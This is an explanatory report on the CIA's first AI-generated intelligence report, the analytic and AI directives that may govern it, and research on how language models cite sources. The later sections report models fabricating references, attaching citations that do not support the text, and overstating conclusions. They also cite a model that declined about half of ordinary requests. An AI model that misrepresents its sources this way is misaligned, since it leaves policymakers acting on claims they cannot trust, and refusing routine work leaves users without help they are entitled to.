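# AI-Written CIA Intelligence Reports: Analytic Standards and Responsibility for Errors

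## What the CIA announced in April 2026

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, largely through human sources, and its analysts assess it for the president and other US officials. On 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the CIA had for the first time used artificial intelligence (AI) to generate an intelligence report. The report is secret, and the public knows about it only from accounts of that speech.

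An AI-written report is one whose text an AI system generated, whatever people did before or after. US intelligence agencies have long held their analysts to written standards for sourcing, stating uncertainty and reasoning, but they wrote those standards with human authors in mind. An AI draft can appear to meet them when it doesn't. Officials who rely on such a draft need a way to test it and need to know which person is responsible for any errors.

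### The speech

Ellis was speaking in Washington at a summit on AI and intelligence hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit focused on technology and national security. He said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The work included processing large datasets and translating languages, according to Politico.

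Most of what Ellis said about analysis concerned the future, and the report is the only finished piece of AI writing that any account of the speech mentions. He said that within the next couple of years the agency would have AI "coworkers" in all of its analytic platforms, the software in which analysts find material and write. According to Politico, he called them "a kind of classified version of generative AI" for basic tasks. They would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment, which usually appear at its start. They would also edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to examine. Ellis expected that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers managing teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

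### Differing accounts of the report

Defense One states most plainly that the agency used AI to generate an intelligence report, but the date is still unclear. It dates this to "last year", which would be 2025, while *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Government Executive's variant of the same story, says only that it happened "recently".

Politico went further and reported that the CIA had created its "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". The phrase also appears in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, a trade-press brief that reprints the opening of Politico's story. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* credits Politico but strengthens the wording to "fully autonomous". On 17 April, eight days after the speech, Semafor published *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).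 Its first sentence repeats the headline's claim as fact, but its last paragraph says only that the report "may be" the first of its kind. Semafor quotes Ellis only on AI coworkers.

The host, SCSP, described the same report in much milder terms. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, its summary of the day, calls it the agency's first "AI-assisted" intelligence report. This account carries some weight because Ellis spoke at SCSP's own event, but it summarizes themes and doesn't try to reproduce his exact words.

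A technologist who listened to the speech wrote in Legaltech Monitor that the report was a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. No other account includes this detail, and he gave no quotation to support it. He was also inconsistent elsewhere in the article, writing at one point that the agency had doubled its reporting on foreign technology and at another that the increase was 200 per cent, which would be a tripling. His remark about the directorate is worth following up, but it is weak evidence on its own.

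None of these writers quoted the sentence in which Ellis announced the report. "Generate", "autonomous", "AI-assisted" and "without human involvement" are all other people's descriptions, and the last has the weakest support. Reporters do quote Ellis using the word "autonomous", but about the mission partner he expects within a decade. He may also have applied it to the report; the printed accounts leave this unclear, though a recording might settle it. SCSP's summary refers readers to videos on its YouTube channel, and its event page, *AI+ Intelligence*, lists Ellis on the agenda and invites visitors to watch the summit, but neither page has a transcript. From the printed accounts, it is safe to say that Ellis said an AI system had generated an intelligence report and that this was a first for the agency.

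The accounts also leave out nearly everything that someone judging the report would want to know:

- its subject, its length and when the agency completed it
- the material behind it, whether agents' reports, intercepted messages, foreign media or a mixture
- the AI model and the company that made it (Ellis wants the agency to buy from several vendors so that "the whims of a single company" cannot hold it back, Defense One reported, but no account names the one involved here)
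- whether anyone checked the text, and at what stage
- who read it, and whether the agency disseminated it at all.

It is unclear whether the CIA disseminated the report. SCSP counts it among the 300 projects, and The Decoder says the agency "tested" those projects. At the same summit, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued that analysts should be free to experiment widely with AI without exposing unrefined output to policymakers. He was not describing this report, but Ellis's known remarks are as consistent with a trial document that stayed inside the agency as with a paper that reached the White House.

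### How the agency normally makes a report

The phrase "intelligence report" covers two kinds of document, and the accounts of the speech do not make clear which kind the AI system wrote.

CIA's *Intelligence Cycle*, an older public explanation, describes a sequence that begins when the president, the National Security Council or a department asks for intelligence. The request becomes a list of specific things to collect. Officers then gather raw information from secret sources and from open ones, such as foreign broadcasts and newspapers. The Directorate of Operations handles clandestine collection from people. A case officer there meets an agent and writes down what the agent said. A reports officer edits that account, describes the source's access and record without identifying the source, and sends the result to cleared readers. This is a raw report, which passes on what a source or sensor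 provided before analysts assess what it means.

The Directorate of Analysis combines raw reports from the Directorate of Operations and other agencies with open material to produce finished assessments for policymakers, as AFIO, the association of former intelligence officers, explains. These assessments, which interpret the information for officials, are called analytic products. CIA's *Directorate of Analysis* lists agent reports, satellite photography, foreign media and sensors among its sources. A CIA brochure says analysts work out what is happening and why, what might come next and what it means for US interests. The best-known analytic product is the President's Daily Brief, to which the agency's analysts were "major contributors", according to CIA's *Think Ahead Directorate of Intelligence*, a 2008 page. Colleagues, managers and editors review drafts of analytic products before they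 go out.

In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes the division more generally, saying that policymakers delegate both their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. A raw report belongs to the senses, and an analytic product belongs to the sense-making.

Suppose, for example, that an official asks whether a foreign navy will base submarines at a certain port within a year. One raw report might relay that an employee of the port authority saw an order to deepen a berth. Its readers need to know whether the employee said so, how he came to see the order and whether his earlier information proved accurate. The analytic product is two pages long, with 40 sourced statements and five judgments, one of which might be that the navy will probably base submarines there within the year. An analyst concluded this from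 the order to deepen the berth, satellite images and perhaps the absence of some other sign. Because no source said it, readers have to ask whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

An AI system that wrote the first document would have put notes or a foreign-language text into a standard format. It could mistranslate a word, drop a "perhaps" or attribute a remark to the wrong person, and someone with the original could find the mistake by comparing the two. An AI system that wrote the second would have weighed conflicting sources and judged how likely an event was, and there is no original to check that judgment against. The rules also differ, because Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for analytic products such as the second document.

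The limited evidence is mixed on whether Ellis meant a raw report or finished analysis. Legaltech Monitor's mention of the Directorate of Operations suggests a raw report. So does older usage inside the agency. In an address to its analysts, a CIA manager listed writing and disseminating "reports" as one step and delivering "finished intelligence analysis" as a later one. If Ellis was using the word in that sense, the milestone was modest. However, Politico presented the announcement as news about analysis, and the coworkers Ellis went on to describe are for analysts. Journalists do not distinguish the terms. Defense One explains the CIA's "foreign intelligence reporting" on technology as a set of "intelligence products".

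### What a large language model does

No account identifies the technology behind the report, but the most likely candidate is a large language model, an AI system that writes by predicting what comes next in a text. Large language models are a type of generative AI, a family that also includes systems that make images and video, and which Fortune (2024) defined as "prediction models trained on vast datasets". In training, software has the model predict each next word or piece of a word in passages from an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Further training makes it follow instructions. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

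A model on its own has no access to an agency's files, so engineers build it into a program that can search them. To answer the question about the invented port, the model writes a search query. The program runs the query and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model may then write more queries, such as on dredging contracts or housing for crews, before it drafts the two pages and attaches a document number to each statement. The program can search by meaning, which is called semantic search, as well as by exact words. According to SCSP's summary, McCool and Bruce Frost, another retired CIA executive, explained the use of semantic search alongside the automatic sorting of data.

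Such a run can go from question to finished draft without human intervention. People will still have chosen the question, decided which files the AI could search and written the instructions, and someone may read the draft afterwards. Politico's "autonomous" and SCSP's "AI-assisted" could therefore both fairly describe the same report, if the first refers only to the drafting and the second to the whole process.

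A language model writes by predicting text, which does not by itself check a sentence against the document it cites. Developers can add that check, and some models keep to their sources better than others, but a fluent paragraph is not evidence that the check took place. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026, warns that AI-generated assessments "sound authoritative", so analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses".

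### The assurances about human decisions

In April, Ellis said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He also said the agency would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", as quoted by Politico.

The first assurance was about the planned coworkers, and the same sentence said that they would help draft key judgments. Those two claims are in tension, because a key judgment is the conclusion of an analyst's thinking, and an analyst who starts from a machine's version has to think only in order to disagree. How much thinking the analyst still does depends on whether the coworker words a conclusion the analyst has already reached or proposes one. In the published accounts, Ellis did not say which it would do. The second assurance followed a prediction that AI could take a larger part in crafting intelligence, so it was also about the future. He did not define a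 key decision, and the phrase need not include approving a particular report. Government Executive's line that humans "would still be looped into the process" is also about the coworkers. None of these statements describes what any person did with the report the agency had already produced.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke in similar terms on 30 June 2026 at an Amazon Web Services event in Washington. The agency published his prepared text as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). "Good intelligence is always going to require good judgement," he said, "and only people can decide which path to follow." The quotation follows a passage on how more officers will have to be as comfortable with code as with human sources, and it concerns the direction the agency takes. Ratcliffe did not mention the AI-written report or say who approves one. He said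 the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" because a risk-free approach to new technology does not exist. That policy is reasonable for buying software, but an analytic product is harder to correct because an official may already have acted on it.

Ellis spoke about AI again on 8 September 2026, at the Billington cybersecurity conference in Washington. MeriTalk reported him saying that the CIA was already giving officers advanced models and expected to find more uses as it combined them with real data. *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026) reports that he also said the agency had completed more than 400 technology purchases within its new six-month target, whereas new technology had once taken two to three years to come into use. He also talked about the speed and scale that AI brings to cyber operations. Neither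 account reports him mentioning the AI-written report or repeating the promise about key decisions.

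## Which rules the report has to meet

The main rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its ICD 203 sets standards for analysis, and its ICD 505, issued in January 2025, governs the AI systems the agencies use. Presidential policy on AI in national security takes precedence over both, and it changed eight weeks after Ellis's speech. Which of these rules applied to the CIA's report depends on whether it was a raw report or an analytic product, and whether it was more than a trial.

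### Where ICD 203 came from

ICD 203 grew out of two intelligence failures. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies held separate pieces of information about the hijackers but did not put them together. In an October 2002 estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor a revived program. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. People now fear that AI drafts will contain the same kind of unsupported claims that human analysts made in that estimate.

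Congress responded in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of director of national intelligence. As ODNI explains, the act also required someone to be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources, and produced with sound tradecraft. Tradecraft here means the methods analysts use to weigh sources, reason and state conclusions. These requirements became the five standards of ICD 203.

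Mike McConnell, then director of national intelligence, issued the first version of ICD 203 on 21 June 2007. In a passage reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, he told analysts and managers to provide assessments that no one had "distorted or altered with the intent of supporting or advocating a particular policy". James Clapper, a later director, replaced that version on 2 January 2015 with ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which is still in force with two technical amendments. One made ODNI's analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias, politicization or poor tradecraft, more independent. This amendment cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022, so it must be later. The other requires agency heads to train analysts in the standards every year, and is probably the revision that ODNI dates to June 2023. ICD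 203 still does not mention AI.

### The five standards and the nine tradecraft standards

Every analytic product has to be consistent with five standards:

- Objective: analysts examine their own assumptions, counter bias and consider contrary information.
- Independent of political consideration: no policy preference shapes the judgments.
- Timely: the analysis reaches officials while they can still act on it.
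- Based on all available sources: the analysis draws on all relevant information and addresses critical gaps.
- Sound in tradecraft: the product meets the nine standards below.

The tradecraft standards require a product to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods (ICD 206 adds detailed sourcing rules)
2. express and explain the uncertainty of its major judgments, using set terms for likelihood
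3. distinguish reported information from analysts' assumptions and judgments
4. assess plausible alternative explanations or outcomes
5. address what matters to its readers and what the analysis implies for them
6. put a clear main message first and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning
7. explain how its judgments differ from earlier analysis, or that they do not
8. make the most accurate judgments the information allows
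9. use maps, charts or other visuals where they help.

Some of these standards are harder for an AI system to meet than they seem. To meet the seventh, the system needs access to what the agency has already published. If last year's assessment called a submarine base at the invented port unlikely and this year's draft calls it likely, the draft has to point out the change and explain what caused it. The eighth includes a warning against avoiding difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model would breach that standard if it hedged all five of its judgments so heavily that none could be proved wrong, even if the text looked careful.

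### Which documents ICD 203 covers

ICD 203 applies to "analytic products" but does not define the term. The 2004 act refers to "finished intelligence products", and ODNI says its reviews cover finished analytic products. Both phrases suggest that the standards cover the two-page assessment of the port but not the raw report of what one port employee saw. If Ellis meant a raw report, criticizing it for omitting alternative hypotheses would make no sense.

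Agencies must also adapt how they apply the standards to suit a product's purpose, sources, production timeline and customers, so a note written overnight during a crisis can be thinner than a long study. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for an AI draft than for a human one, because the AI draft takes minutes to write and most of the night is left for checking it.

It is less clear whether the standards apply to a trial document. Agency heads must ensure that products their agency has "produced and disseminated" apply the standards properly, and a draft that never left the CIA would not trigger that duty. But the general requirement covers "all" analytic products and does not mention dissemination. The answer may depend on whether an experiment counts as a product, which ICD 203 leaves open.

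The public rules for raw reports are much less extensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists several that probably apply, including ICD 304 on human intelligence, ICD 310 on coordinating clandestine collection abroad, ICD 501 on sharing information between agencies and ICD 710 on classification and control markings. It also lists guidance on requests for the identities of US persons in disseminated reports. Judging by their titles, these directives cover who collects intelligence, who may see it and how to mark it. None clearly sets standards for how well a raw report conveys what its source said, as ICD 203 does for analysis. Any such standards are probably in the CIA's internal instructions to its reports officers.

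### Whether a report with no analyst can comply

ICD 203 assumes that a person does the analysis. It requires analysts to work "with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning" and to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. It defines confidence as the analyst's confidence. Under its accuracy standard, the message that reaches the reader should match what the analyst meant to convey. If an AI system wrote the report and no analyst formed a view of the question, it is unclear whose awareness, confidence or intention these passages refer to.

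On one reading, only the product matters, so an AI-written report can comply fully. All nine tradecraft standards set out what "analytic products should" do, and ODNI checks compliance by evaluating finished products. A reviewer doesn't need to know who wrote the port assessment to see whether it describes its sources and considers alternatives.

The other answer is that the analyst's conduct matters too. The objectivity standard places its duties on analysts, and it uses "must" where the tradecraft standards mostly use "should". A reviewer cannot confirm from the text alone that anyone met those duties. Suppose the draft on the port lists the assumption that the deeper berth is not for cargo ships. That is useful, but the model generated the list too, and it may not describe what produced the judgment. The model might have written "probably" because three older assessments in its search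 results used the word. Under ICD 203, analysts should be alert to this kind of influence from existing positions.

The wording favors the second answer, but some passages support it more than others. The line about the analyst's intended message is mainly a warning against ambiguous writing, and reading it as a ban on machine drafting would be a stretch. The objectivity standard is stronger support, because without an analyst nobody can carry out its duties. An analyst who studied the evidence and adopted the draft as their own view could probably satisfy it. If nobody did, a report could pass ODNI's product review and still fall short of ICD 203 as written.

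### What ICD 505 requires of the AI system

ICD 505 applies to AI systems, so it matters much less whether the report was raw or finished. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The current text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was later amended to take account of President Trump's first-day orders on diversity programs. It covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, acquire or use, or that others use on their behalf. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A large language model that drafts reports fits that definition.

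There are three exemptions:

- AI that is free to the public, when an agency uses it unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else (the directive's risk management framework still applies)
- the testing of a product to decide whether to buy it, as long as the agency does not otherwise use it in operations
- AI that a parent department provides, when it is not for intelligence purposes and not on intelligence networks.

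The CIA has no parent department, and a system that searched its secret files would hardly be on public terms, so only the testing exemption might matter here. ICD 505 did not apply if the agency generated the report only to compare vendors, unless officers then used the report in their work.

For AI that it covers, ICD 505 requires each agency to have a process for approving a system for "use or reuse" and to ensure that the system suits the particular use. If the CIA approves a model for translation, for instance, that approval alone should not allow officers to have it write assessments. Agencies must also test their systems for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose. A vendor's update might, for example, make a model more likely to drop a qualifying word from a source.

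Each system must be auditable, and the agency must audit it periodically and keep the results in a form its personnel can verify. Once ODNI has designated a central registry, the agency must also enter each model in it so that other agencies can find out what is in use. Data should be traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". For the port assessment, that could mean recording every document the program retrieved, including those the draft does not cite.

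Agencies can waive the minimum risk management practices themselves. They must report a waiver within three days to the chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. No one has to tell the public, so the absence of a published waiver for the CIA's report is weak evidence that there wasn't one. ICD 505 also doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so a system could be approved, audited and listed in the registry and still write bad analysis.

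ICD 505 addresses the quality of analysis mainly in one clause, which requires agencies, "when relevant", to design and deploy AI "to enable IC [intelligence community] personnel to adhere to analytic standards", including those in ICD 203 and ICD 206. The clause makes people responsible for meeting the standards and gives AI a supporting role, which strengthens the case that an analyst's conduct counts. The only specific step it includes is that agencies should share information with AI systems, and share the systems' outputs, under existing sharing rules. It does not require anyone to test drafts against the nine tradecraft standards.

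The directives leave a similar gap on bias. ICD 505 has its own provisions on unlawful discrimination and unintended bias, but for analytic bias it refers readers to ICD 203, which relies on analysts to notice their own biases. Neither directive explains how an agency should check for analytic bias in a draft that no analyst wrote.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Much of ICD 505 depends on NSM-25, the memorandum on AI in national security that President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (Brainard, 2024), released the same day, called it the first of its kind. The memorandum aimed to speed up the use of AI while protecting rights and safety, and a companion framework contained the detailed rules. The framework's prohibited uses included disseminating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without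 adequately warning readers. ICD 505 requires agencies to include the use restrictions and minimum practices from these two documents in their risk management, and to carry out impact assessments consistent with them.

NSM-25 was in force when the CIA generated its report and when Ellis announced it. President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which has four pillars:

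- Adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay".
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test it, and no company may be able to disable or materially change it without the government's approval.
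- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and their heads answer for compliance.

NSPM-11 does not mention ICD 203 or analytic standards. Its closest term is reliability, which it defines as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition can be applied to a system that writes reports only after someone decides what the reports are required to do. An agency could use ICD 203 for this purpose, but the memorandum does not require it.

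Commentators disagree about how much has changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

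Nguyen and Horowitz view the memorandum more favorably in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" in the policy itself, though he doubts people will trust this White House to carry it out.

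Horowitz is right about the principles, since both administrations wanted faster adoption with people accountable for the results. But the detailed rules matter more for an AI-written report, and NSPM-11 removed them before anyone had written new ones. These included the framework's prohibition on unmarked AI analysis, which has no equivalent in NSPM-11. ICD 505 has its own labelling rule, so it matters whether that directive is still in force.

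### Whether ICD 505 survived

ICD 505 probably survived NSPM-11, which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing the guidance. That phrase could cover ICD 505, whose stated aims include advancing the goals of NSM-25. But ICD 505 rests on other legal authority, including the National Security Act and a statute that, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the director to maintain AI policies for the agencies. NSPM-11 also orders agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance is out, which implies that those policies continue in the meantime. And ODNI still included ICD 505 in its list of directives in July 2026, a month after the rescission.

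No revised ICD 505 appears to be public. The rules on approval, testing, audit and registration can work without NSM-25, but the use restrictions and minimum practices now refer to documents that the president has withdrawn. ODNI may have copied the minimum practices into its own risk management framework, as ICD 505 directed. It is not publicly known whether that copy remains in effect or itself counts as associated guidance.

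NSPM-11 set deadlines for filling the gap. By 3 September 2026, the interagency Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the White House budget office were to issue a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. The policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The White House was to issue a classified annex by the same date. By 3 October, intelligence and defense officials were to submit standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks.

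A week after NSPM-11, the president issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which reorganized the committee that has to help write the governance policy. NSPM-12 is about cybersecurity and does not contain the missing AI rules.

The governance policy does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, three months after its deadline. Officials may have finished it and kept it secret, and the testing methods need White House review before any publication. The director of national intelligence would be responsible for revising ICD 505. Jay Clayton held that post in October, when the president had just put him in charge of White House AI policy as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

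## Tracing each statement to its source

The first tradecraft standard in ICD 203 requires an analytic product to identify the sources behind its judgments and describe whatever affects their quality and credibility. ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, gives the details and requires more than citations. The Federation of American Scientists dates it to 22 January 2015. Language models add citations readily, but many of those citations prove wrong when someone checks the source, so a model's draft can appear to meet the standard when it does not.

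### What ICD 206 requires

ICD 206 defines the documents it covers more narrowly than ICD 203 does. Its glossary describes a disseminated analytic product as one that an agency's analysts created, that the agency "reviewed or validated", and that went to readers outside the agency. This definition would exclude a trial document that never left the CIA and, oddly, a report that the agency sent out without any review. But ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208, 2017) requires all analytic products to follow ICD 206's sourcing rules, so an agency could hardly avoid those rules by failing to review a report.

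The invented assessment of the port shows what the rules mean in practice. Its five judgments depend on 40 sourced statements. The sources are raw reports from an employee of the port authority, satellite images, local newspaper articles and a dredging company's published contract. ICD 206 requires or encourages three kinds of sourcing information:

- A source reference citation is a numbered endnote that identifies the document. It gives the originator, an identifier, the date, the page and the classification, and usually the title. Note 12 might read, in simplified form: "CIA, report 4471, *Order to Deepen Berth Six*, 9 March 2026, page 2, Secret."
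- A source descriptor explains how good the source is, either in the text or in the endnote: "a port authority employee who saw the order himself and whose earlier reports proved accurate".
- A source summary statement assesses the sources together: "We rely mainly on one employee of the port authority. Satellite images confirm the dredging, but we have no reporting from inside the navy."

ICD 206 strongly encourages the summary statement but does not require it. Endnotes are mandatory whenever the text cites a source directly, or when a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on one. Each endnote should cite "the most original source" that is usable, and if the source's relevance is not immediately clear, the text must explain it. The directive also warns against exhaustive lists of sources. In a crisis, an agency may issue a product without full sourcing but must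 reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

A newer standard, ICS 206-01 of December 2024, covers public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that it sets out how agencies cite such data, including services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, it also tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool. An analyst who uses a model to summarize the employee's report about the berth still needs to name the report as well as the tool, because the report is the most original source.

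### How a model produces a sourced text

Programs that write cited reports often divide the work among several AI components. One searches for documents and extracts passages, another writes notes on them, and a third assembles the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three such open-source programs by comparing sentences from each component with the material that component had received, which shows where errors enter.

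The program first retrieves documents, and it can miss one that matters. The document may spell the port's name differently or be in a restricted file that the program has no permission to open. Checking the citations will not reveal that a document is missing. If the missing document says that the navy cancelled its order for mooring equipment, all 40 statements about the port could be correct and the main judgment still wrong.

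Next the program selects passages, which can lose their context. For example, it may extract "the berth will be ready by June" from a paragraph that began "the contractor hopes". This step was fairly reliable in tests by Hirsch and colleagues, where 3.8% of extracts from a single document were faulty in Nvidia's AI-Q and 6.4% in a program called MS-Agent.

Most problems arise when the model writes sentences that combine passages. In AI-Q, 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes drawn from several documents contained an error, and most of those errors were content the documents did not support. A small model wrote the notes, so a stronger one would probably make fewer errors.

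Merging sources can also produce words that nobody said. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes a ChatGPT answer that quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had paraphrased this as a "stupid" trade war. The evaluator thought ChatGPT had probably taken its wording from the paraphrase. In the port report, an AI could combine the employee's remark about a deeper berth with a newspaper's guess about submarines into one sentence in which the employee reports a berth for submarines.

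A model can also count one source several times. Suppose the port employee talks to the CIA, to an allied intelligence service and to a local journalist. The program finds three documents and writes that "multiple sources" report the order, although there is only one witness. ICD 206's preference for the most original source helps only if the documents show where their information came from, and often they don't. In one answer in the EBU study, Google's Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled newspaper article.

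The last step is attaching citations. The model can add them as it writes, with the source passages in its input, or a program can search for a source after the sentence is finished. The second method is risky because the search will tend to find a document on the same subject whether or not it supports the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saxena and colleagues compared the two methods in 2025 and found a trade-off between how many statements get a citation and how many citations are correct.

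When linking a statement to its source, the model may invent a document, cite a real one that does not support the statement, or leave out one of two documents that the statement needs. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in finished reports came from the component that assembled the reports. About 70% of that component's errors were citation errors, and the rest were unsupported content.

### Why describing a source is harder than citing it

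Anyone with access can check a citation by opening the document. A source descriptor is harder to check because it describes a person or a sensor, and the document may not contain that information. ICD 203 lists the factors a descriptor can cover, including the source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information and the possibility of deception. For the port employee, a reader would want to know what he gets in return for reporting and whether the navy might have wanted him to see the order.

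Analysts learn about a source partly from the short description, or descriptor, that a reports officer attaches to a raw report. ICD 206 requires descriptors for intelligence sources to come from the source documents, and anyone who substantially changes one must say so and give a reason. A model can comply by copying the descriptor, and ordinary software can check the copy word for word. But an accurately copied descriptor may not fit every statement from the source. An employee with good access to a port authority's orders may know only gossip about the navy's plans. If the same descriptor accompanies both kinds of statement, the gossip looks much more reliable than it is.

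The remaining information may be in an operational file that few people can open, or only in a case officer's memory. The officer may have noticed, for instance, that the employee became vague when asked for a date. A human analyst can at least ask for this information, but a model can use only what someone has written down and allowed it to search. If its instructions require a descriptor for every source, it may write a plausible one, such as "a reliable source with good access", with no information to support it. This is probably the most dangerous kind of invented text in an AI-written report, because most readers can't check it.

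ICD 206 lets analysts write their own descriptors for most public sources, so a model may have no official wording to copy and has to judge credibility itself. Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, complained in the EBU study that AI assistants treated social media posts, personal blogs and established news organizations as equally reliable. Czech Radio found that ChatGPT and Copilot had both cited a website that the Czech army's secret service had designated as spreading Russian disinformation. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a similar case. A government that wants to mislead an intelligence service can plant false material in public or pass it through a human source. A citation to that material would still be accurate, so readers have to rely on the description of the source for protection.

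The source summary statement is even harder to write. A model can count its documents and identify which ones agree. But to report that the agency has no reporting from inside the navy, it needs records of what the agency's collectors have tried and failed to get, in addition to its own search results.

### How often citations fail

Invented references are the best-known failure, and some models produce them far more often than others. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) analyzed 24,518 responses to requests for medical references and counted 55% as fabricated, meaning that a search of bibliographic databases could not find the cited title.

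Some newer models did much better, with fabrication rates of 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Mistral Small, released in March 2026, had a rate of 71.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and roughly one in five of the answers it did give was a fabrication.

Models that can search the web also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 addresses from ten systems. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed. Companies have since replaced most of the ten systems.

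Citations to real documents that don't support the text are a larger problem. In the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of four AI assistants in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 answers. Thirty-one per cent had significant sourcing problems, such as citing a source that did not contain the claim or giving no source at all. Gemini accounted for much of this, with problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of the references "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of research without supporting the text.

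Those figures are for whole answers from products that are now a year and a half old. Onweller and colleagues tested later models and judged individual citations. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and used another AI model to compare each statement with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported the facts in the text. The test was strict in that it treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failures may involve sentences that the citation was not meant to cover.

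As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agency should therefore not assume that a report's citations are more reliable because the program consulted more documents.

Other tests give lower error rates. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources. The tests' tasks and definitions differ too much for any single figure to apply to the CIA's report.

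A statement can also have some support and still claim more than its sources justify. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured this in seven systems, including models from 2026. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI component collected evidence for the conclusion from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. In every test, at least 22% of conclusions were materially overstated. The figure was about 25% for OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, around half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In the port report, the statement "the navy is preparing the port for submarines" might cite three real documents, two of which say that the work would also suit cargo ships.

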